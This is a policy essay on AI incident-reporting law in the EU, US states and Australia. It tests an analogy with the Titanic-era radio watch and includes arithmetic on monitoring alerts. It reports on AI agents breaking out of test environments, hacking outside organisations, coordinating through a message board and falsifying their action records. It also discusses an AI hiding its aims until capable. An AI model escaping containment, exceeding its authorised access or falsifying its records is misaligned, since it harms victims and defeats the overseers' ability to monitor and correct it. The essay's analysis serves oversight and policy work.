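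Almost nobody has to comply with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain the test for which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before those dates.

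The Omnibus therefore postponed one of the EU's two AI reporting duties six days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. The timing was a coincidence, since the Commission had proposed the amendments the previous November. The law also simplified reporting for a company that builds a product on its own general-purpose model. The company will report that product's serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities.

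Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act lets companies rely on it to show that they comply. Signatories send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

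The Commission has also published a form for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's terms, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little less nervous about reporting, although the facts in a report could still lead to a fine.

### Whether the EU duty covered the Hugging Face attack

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

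- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and an online library of AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The agents copied four private collections of code. This might count as harm to property, but it is hard to call it serious without knowing what the code was worth. A breach of fundamental rights would probably require something like exposing personal data.

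Fischer and Presta therefore think the definition arguably does not cover the attack. They note that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's case was reportable, though future ones may not be.

The code of practice partly supports Bastians and Herbosch. It sets a reporting deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so a company that signed it can hardly argue that a cyberattack never qualifies. A court could still decide that neither a voluntary code nor a guideline can widen the definition in the Act. On balance, the safer reading for a signatory like OpenAI was that it had to report, but the duty is less certain than it should be for such a prominent case.

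A more basic objection is that the attack happened during research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads this exclusion together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" to mean that a developer has no Article 55 duties for a model until it offers the model in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports lawyers' view that the research exemption covers testing.

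The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption seems strongest for the unreleased prototype that took part in the attack. But the tests also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on sale in Europe, there seems to be little reason to exempt its attacks just because OpenAI was running it.

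OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, whether or not it had to. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not file a formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv also notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until this is settled, a company can report an attack that the victim has already made public and leave others unreported without plainly breaking the law.

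### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before the requests. Constantin reports that the Office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

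In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. According to the article, which Constantin relays, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests because it found those documents insufficient.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Its question about effects in the EU suggests that it might not treat a breach like the Medicare one as its concern, even though that breach involved the same company and similar agents.

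As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that they could begin that month or be delayed until January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received". If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

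Nearly five months after the attack, the one binding duty that plausibly covered it had led only to correspondence. That isn't necessarily slow for a new regulator with a disputed legal basis. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people at the end of July, about one for each company that soon received a request. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 more.

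The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build products on other firms' models. These could reveal incidents that a developer has not reported, much as employees revealed the German wiki case by talking to reporters. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several European non-profits and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and say they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

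### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this results in death or injury
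- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

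The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only SB 53's last category, which covers deception and doesn't require harm, could apply. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and METR later found that some had falsified part of the record of their actions. SB 53 excludes deception during a test meant to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so that exclusion might not have applied.

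The case would then depend on whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Someone worried about 700 agents attacking a company together could argue that it did. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications METR saw were minor. The developer makes this judgement first, and usually nobody else has the evidence to question it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which seems right.

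New York came close to adopting a much more suitable definition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. In both cases, the Act required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so companies could still have disputed whether an incident qualified. But the Hugging Face attack fits this definition far better than California's.

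Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as Fischer and Presta note, uses essentially California's definition. The state settled on this definition, which is based mainly on severe harm, months before the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke out without causing severe harm.

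Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law and again has much the same definition. According to Huxiu's commentary, it is stronger in another respect because it explicitly covers a model's development and requires a yearly outside audit. An audit might have caught OpenAI's earlier warnings, but only if the auditors had looked at test logs.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

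| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Postponed in practice | 2 to 15 days | No; it covers high-risk systems |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Probably not |
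| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; binding from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; binding from early 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |

The reporting deadlines differ in starting point as well as length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. The New York governor's office described its 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That could be later, since a company may spend weeks deciding whether a strange log entry amounts to an incident, so New York's shorter deadline would not necessarily produce an earlier report.

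OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. If the breach had qualified, any of these deadlines would have brought the report forward by 14 to 26 days, but none would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

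The report would also have gone to the wrong place to help Australia. Developers report to Brussels under the EU duty, to the state's Office of Emergency Services in California, which also accepts reports from the public, and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. These laws require a developer to tell a regulator, but do not generally require it to tell the organisation its agent has attacked. California also requires developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that rule would not have applied to a statistics portal.

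Older American laws have the opposite gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) lists these laws. All 50 states have breach-notice laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it matters to investors. These duties mostly fall on the company whose systems were breached. If an AI agent steals customers' data from a company, that company has to notify them, but the agent's developer may not have to disclose anything.

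Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission. When an agent acts without instructions, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended the break-in. Merken and Scarcella think the Justice Department could still argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed the crime, but that argument would be about punishment long after the incident.

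Penalties for failing to report an incident vary widely. In the EU, a developer with annual sales of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million, although smaller ones that train large enough models must also report. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a regulator would discover half of all hidden incidents, a $1 million penalty is enough to discourage concealment only when disclosure would cost the company less than $1 million. Losing customers' trust could easily cost a frontier developer more.

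### Near misses and the duty to respond

None of these duties clearly covers a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that Gomez and colleagues made earlier in 2026. They found that neither law requires developers to report near misses. Neither provides a way to treat an incident as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible, or to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. SB 53's deception category is a partial exception, since it can cover a dangerous event before anyone is hurt.

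The rule on small incidents matters more for AI agents than it would for ships, because many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and systems in ten test runs. Individually, most such actions would fall below any threshold based on deaths or billions of dollars.

The laws also cover reporting incidents to an authority in more detail than responding to them. Article 55 requires a developer to report possible corrective measures. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, but mostly lets them decide what the plan contains. The EU has the most extensive enforcement powers, which Uuk's summary of the open letter describes as ranging from evaluating a model to removing it from the market. The United States has no general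 federal power of this kind, though members of Congress have proposed one.

### Voluntary measures in the United States

President Trump's administration has so far responded with agreements and advice. In late September the White House released a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's term for highly capable AI. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of controls and audits. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also demanded disclosures from developers. These demands put pressure on developers but, unlike a statute, do not create a standing duty.

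The guidance published in October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is more useful for deciding what counts as an incident. It comes from the federal standards institute (NIST), the electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

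It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set. The actions "may or may not affect an external party", and they need not cause harm or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

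The Hugging Face attack easily meets this definition, and the false police tip and the visa applications would too. So would some events before the attack. By about 26 May, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If a binding 15-day deadline for reporting control incidents had run from that date, OpenAI would have had to report to the government by about 10 June, a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the report, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and the attack still happened.

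The word "uninstructed" could cause disputes, because an agent's action counts only if neither its operator nor an attacker directed it. In Irregular's misconfigured test, the model was instructed to attack a made-up company and attacked a real site instead. A developer could argue that the model followed its instructions. The guidance probably still covers this case, because its examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. Some ambiguity is acceptable in a voluntary text, but a statute that borrowed the wording would have to specify whether such actions count as uninstructed.

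Several of the practices correspond closely to what went wrong in 2026. They include limiting agents' communication with each other, restricting them to an approved list of network connections, and making sure containment works before restarting. OpenAI's agents got out again a day after it resumed its tests. The agencies also want developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, and to run drills for detecting and reporting incidents. These precautions are sensible and cost little compared with training a model.

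The guidance cannot force companies to report incidents. It recommends that developers define their own severity scores for incidents and leaves a common scale for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies following the guidance could judge similar events differently.

### Proposals in Congress and Australia

On 19 November three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes compulsory safety plans and incident reporting for frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. The bill would also extend to incident response by giving the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

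The bill would set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas a weak federal law that replaced state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Jacobs cited the incidents as the reason to act, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

The sponsors published the outline about six weeks before the end of that Congress and were still asking for advice on the text. They will almost certainly have to introduce the bill in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

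Merken and Scarcella describe two other approaches. One bill would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". This bill comes closest to requiring reports of near misses. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care, under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions. A duty of care might improve safety more than a reporting rule would, but it would give companies much more to oppose, since "reasonable" could cover almost anything they do. All of these bills remain proposals.

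Australia has not yet passed a new law on AI incidents. Since the Medicare breach, the government has accepted 18 recommendations, but it has committed only to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, which could be part of the legislation it plans for 2027. Late notice was the most obvious cause of public anger, so an AI company that finds its agent inside an Australian government website has a strong political reason to tell somebody quickly, but there is still no new law that specifically requires it to.

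### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they have to protect themselves from models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents, and recorded which were missing.

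Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. About three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

Incident reports mostly go through channels that governments built for other purposes, such as supervising banks or online platforms. These channels already have offices and staff, but they usually cover companies that use AI, not the ones that train it. A bank might have to report that a chatbot gave customers bad advice, while a foreign developer whose agent broke into the same bank might not have to report anything to the bank's regulator.

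The survey is a working draft, and it counts provisions without measuring compliance. A country with one enforceable duty could be better protected than one with five strategy documents. The survey also predates most governments' responses to the summer's incidents. Its main finding is probably still sound, because the gap between what governments have written down and what they can enforce is so large.

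Countries without strong rules might benefit from the EU's, but legal scholars disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a developer can easily give European regulators full documents and everyone else the minimum, because this doesn't require changing the model. The opposing argument is that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model, so improvements made for Europe carry over everywhere. Each argument is plausible for different duties. Better containment during testing would protect people in any country, but an incident report filed in Brussels helps Australia only if the AI Office or the developer passes it on.

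## The comparison tested: what a continuous watch would change for AI

The argument from the Titanic is roughly that an accident exposed a gap in an existing law, lawmakers closed it with a simple duty that has lasted, and they should now close the gap in AI incident law the same way. The history holds up fairly well, but the extension to AI is shakier, because the radio watch fixed a problem with receiving messages, and most of the AI incidents of 2026 went wrong before anybody had sent a report.

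### A law with a gap in it

The Wireless Ship Act of 1910 required a radio and an operator but no listening hours, so the Californian could obey it and still miss the distress call. The first AI laws left a similar gap. They required reports mainly of very grave harm, so a developer could lawfully stay silent about an agent that had broken into another company. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had pointed out the gap in July, soon after OpenAI's announcement.

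The comparison is weaker in Europe. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and Bastians and Herbosch think it was required to. GovAI criticizes the EU's rules because they do not require an outside investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

The two gaps also need different fixes. In 1912 everybody knew what a distress call was, so Congress only had to require someone to listen for it. With AI, lawmakers first have to decide what a company must report. A round-the-clock office in California would have heard nothing about Hugging Face, because OpenAI probably had no duty to call it.

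GovAI makes seven recommendations, none of which is about having someone on duty at all hours to read incident reports. It wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must keep. Finally, it proposes to trial safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly, and to make developers plan repairs that someone then checks.

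### The Medicare breach under better rules

The Medicare breach is the best case for testing what a watch would have changed, because the date of every stage is known. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. The table shows how long each stage took and how long it might have taken under three successive improvements.

| Stage | What happened | 72-hour reporting deadline | Deadline and instant handling by government | Both, and discovery within a day |
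|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 54 days | 54 | 54 | 1 |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 29 days | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Email to Prime Minister's office | 9 days | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 92 days | 66 | 57 | 4 |

A 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's law would have saved Australia 26 days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A 24-hour deadline would have saved another two days, very little compared with the weeks that passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report.

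Faster government handling could have saved at most nine days, and a staffed receiving point (the office or inbox that receives reports, and the people who read them) would not have saved all nine. In Information Age's timeline, finding the email and confirming the weakness took the first five days, and somebody on duty around the clock could have saved most of them. The news then took another four days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Shortening that second delay needs a rule about whom to wake, because it was more like the problem on the Californian's bridge than the one in its radio room.

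The table's figure of 54 days is less certain than it looks. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier. It was searching its records because of the Hugging Face attack, which it did not connect to its own agents until about 20 July, so it probably discovered the breach between 31 and 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI found it on the earliest of those dates, it then took 52 days to send the email, and a 72-hour deadline would have saved 49 of them. Slow reporting may therefore have caused more of the delay than slow detection. But even then, OpenAI took a month to find the breach, which no reporting deadline could have shortened, and found it only because its agents had attacked someone else.

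Reporting could not have stopped the Medicare breach, because the agent finished its work in about an hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes incident reporting in general as a way to limit further harm and expose weak controls, not to prevent the hazard beforehand. With earlier news, Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal weeks sooner. Hugging Face might have benefited more. OpenAI's agents began breaking into it 22 days after the Medicare breach, so a company that noticed that breach within a day would have had three weeks to act on it. But OpenAI had other warnings in those weeks and carried on testing, so one more might not have been enough.

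### Whose watch was missing

The Titanic's crew knew they were in trouble, but the radio watch was missing on other ships. In the Medicare case, neither the agent's operator nor the victim knew there was a problem, so nobody called for help. The closest equivalent to the radio watch is therefore a developer's continuous monitoring of its own systems, which is part of the "detect" step.

The Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. The year before, OpenAI had told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs". It probably had, but people can only start to respond once they know that something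 has happened.

OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach in its own records, so monitoring after the fact was possible. It is harder to say whether a monitor could have caught the breach live. The agent's task was to research medical spending on the web, so a visit to a government statistics site would have looked normal. A monitor would have had to detect what the agent did on the site.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten voluntary practices. One is monitoring for unexpected activity, and another is checking and protecting the monitors themselves. The second matters about as much as the first, because a broken monitor, like a broken ship's alarm, gives no warning. The agencies also want developers to build ways to block or shut down agents quickly. This goes beyond what a radio operator could do, because a machine that detects a breakout can also cut the connection,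 while a ship's alarm still needs a captain to act on it.

A continuous watch helps only if someone acts on its alerts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and the people on call advised against stopping the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026, before any of these incidents became public. The brief separates reporting from response and warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. A duty to monitor does not create that capacity either.

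A mandate on developers would also miss a lot. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines, which no developer watches, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

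*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar limit from the technical side. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds that fifteen already rest on technology that major providers run commercially. But this helps only if whoever runs the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and users who retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. A law could therefore soon require a watch at the big companies, but it would not cover someone running a downloaded model, much as the act of 1912 did not cover a steamer that never called at an American port.

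### Five people and five hundred alerts

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and someone on a 40-hour week averages perhaps 34 after holidays, illness and training. If each person costs an employer $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the post costs $1 million a year. Shipowners in 1912 employed two operators, who would each have had to listen for 84 hours a week to keep a continuous watch.

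This is a small expense for a frontier developer, but a small company or a town council could not afford it, and an agent might attack them too. They would need a shared receiving point, just as ships close to land relied on shore stations. Services Australia's case was the cheapest to fix, because the agency already ran a 24-hour security centre and only had to connect the public inbox to it. The American government was still working on its own version in the autumn. Hoefer reports that in mid-October the White House's task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to flag incidents.

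Staffing the watch is easier than giving the staff alerts worth reading. Consider a hypothetical monitor that examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are serious. It catches 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- Genuine alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5
- Share of alerts that are genuine: 9.5 ÷ 509 = 1.9%

Although the monitor sounds very accurate, only about one alert in 54 is real. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the 509 alerts take 170 hours, enough to keep a single post busy around the clock for a week. Anyone in this job would soon learn that the next alert is almost certainly false. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts its staff were getting in June, but people who see mostly false alerts will tend to give the advice those staff gave. Ships' crews switched off their receivers for the same reason.

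Catching more of the serious events barely helps, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise 500 false alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, since about half of the alerts would then be genuine. A second check on each alert would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 34 alerts would remain, nine of them real. In practice, both checks would probably make mistakes on the same unusual cases, so the gain would be smaller.

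Even a very accurate monitor would produce more false alarms than a small team could check. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At one false alarm per thousand runs, every billion runs would produce a million false alarms, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 200 people a full year. Software will have to do most of the monitoring and initial sorting. The five people would handle what was left, and somebody would have to test regularly whether the software was discarding alerts it should have passed on.

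### How much to report

The same arithmetic applies to the reports a regulator receives, and it is behind the main disagreement between GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum. GovAI wants the mandatory system to include near misses, while the Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. The Forum argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost, and that companies will share fewer early warnings if sharing one can trigger a legal duty.

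The first argument is valid but limited. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and treats the proper scope of a mandate as unsettled. But volume justifies sorting near misses rather than leaving them out. Developers could telephone about an agent loose on the internet and send everything less serious in a monthly file, which analysts could search for patterns during normal working hours.

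The second argument has been partly tested. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says that this has led to concrete safety improvements, though its brief doesn't describe any. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, yet Anthropic began looking for breakouts in its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Perhaps nobody used the private channel, or perhaps nobody thought the May events worth mentioning. Either way, voluntary sharing failed in the one case that outsiders can check. The Forum also represents the companies that a mandate would bind, which is a reason to want more evidence than it offers.

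The two sides are closer on deadlines than they look. The Forum objects to short deadlines if they assume that a company has already found the root cause. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its silence towards Australia. The two-stage reports that Wei and Heim suggest would meet this objection, because the root-cause analysis can wait for the second report.

### Where ships and AI developers differ

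Ships and AI developers differ in several ways that could make the analogy useless, though some of these differences weaken it less than they first seem to.

The most obvious difference is that the crew of a sinking ship wants to be heard, while a developer that reports an incident gets no rescue and may get a lawsuit. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. But when the alarm depended on a captain's judgement, embarrassment could delay it at sea too, even with the captain's own life at stake, as the Morro Castle's late SOS showed.

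Aviation may offer a partial answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU regulation that makes some aviation reports compulsory, removes identifying details and protects those who report honest mistakes, so a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the reporter. The paper suggests something similar for the AI Act. But aviation's protection mostly helps individual pilots and mechanics, while under the AI Act the reporter is the company whose conduct may be at fault. After a 2021 workshop on learning from cyberattacks, Harvard's Belfer Center called for separating fact-finding from fault-finding, which is harder when both concern the same company.

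GovAI's proposals to keep a company's report out of court and to make the company preserve its logs would work well together. A plaintiff could still prove what happened from the logs, and the company would lose little by being frank in its report. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, an opinion piece about a proposed AI reporting system, offers a neat formula for disclosure, "reports confidential, lessons public".

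Another objection is that a distress call is unmistakable, whereas people argue about whether something was an AI incident at all. This is true, but distress signals became unmistakable through agreements between governments, first on the radio alarm signal and later on a distinct colour for rockets.

Lawmakers could do some of the same for AI by listing events that need no judgement, such as a sealed test environment connecting to the internet or an agent using a password nobody gave it. If developers kept an approved list of network connections, as the American guidance recommends, any attempt to go beyond it would be a clear signal. Triggers like these would have caught the escape that led to Hugging Face. They would probably have missed the Medicare breach because that agent had permission to browse, so a list of triggers can't replace judgement altogether.

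An AI incident may also harm someone unconnected with the system. Passengers on a sinking ship benefit directly from the distress call, but Services Australia had no connection with the test that harmed it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the American guidance for leaving victims exposed. That seems slightly unfair, because the guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, though the practice is voluntary and victims cannot insist on it.

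This difference strengthens the case for a mandate. Chamberlain justified inspecting radios on the same ground, and an AI developer has even less reason than a shipowner to pay for a stranger's safety. The difference also means that the organisation whose systems the agent entered should be notified at least as soon as the regulator, and should be able to find out whose agent it was. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack, but apparently not who was running it. A ship's radio messages carried its call letters. GovAI's proposal on tracing agents would provide similar identification, at least for developers willing to label their agents.

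The pace of technological change is a bigger problem. AI models change within months, while SOLAS took 15 years to get from its first version to its second. The radio watch probably survived in part because governments let the method change. Most AI duties lack this flexibility because they apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. Ansari argues that this threshold is already out of date. A smaller model can make up for less training by attempting a problem many times, or by working inside software that gives it tools and memory. A law based on training would then exempt systems as dangerous as the ones it covers. An incident duty could avoid this by applying to anyone who runs an agent that does certain things, whatever the agent's size. But it would cover far more companies, and similar breadth has held up CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law.

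### Warning shots

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the first grave AI failure could be so large that nobody is in a position to write the rule afterwards. The Titanic disaster killed about 1,500 people, but others could learn from it, and other ships went on sailing under better rules.

Whether that matters depends partly on whether smaller failures come first. People who worry about AI call such a failure a warning shot if it is bad enough to show the danger but small enough to survive. There is good reason to expect some, because in most industries minor accidents greatly outnumber major ones. If there were ten moderate AI failures for every catastrophic one, and they happened in random order, the chance that a moderate one came first would be ten in eleven.

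The weak point is "at random", because an AI system, unlike a ship, might try to hide its faults. A system that wanted something its developers would refuse might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed, and people would then learn very little about the large failure from the small ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nothing like this, and they left a long trail of messages. But some had also falsified their records, and a more capable agent might falsify them well enough that people would have no warning.

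A warning also has to persuade people, and the incidents of 2026 can be read in more than one way. A sceptic can point to misconfigured networks, a contractor's mistake and switched-off safeguards, all ordinary computer security failures. Someone more worried can also accurately describe hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that none of their operators wanted. If Kahn's findings on environmental votes also apply to AI, such events will change few people's minds.

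We may learn more from near misses than from one big shock. Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. Near misses are also available to study now. Someone who expects a clear warning shot might reasonably wait for it before legislating, but anyone who doubts that one will come has to learn from small events, which requires a rule for collecting reports of them.

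A warning shot is also much more useful to a government that has already drafted its rule, because a grave failure could happen while the rule is being made. Suppose that a grave AI failure happens on average once in ten years (another invented figure) and that a warning shot has just occurred. The chance of a grave failure within the next 14 weeks, the time Congress took to require the radio watch, is about 3%. The chance is about 42% over five and a half years, the time most American companies have waited for a cyber reporting duty since the Colonial Pipeline attack.

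### Drafting the rule in advance

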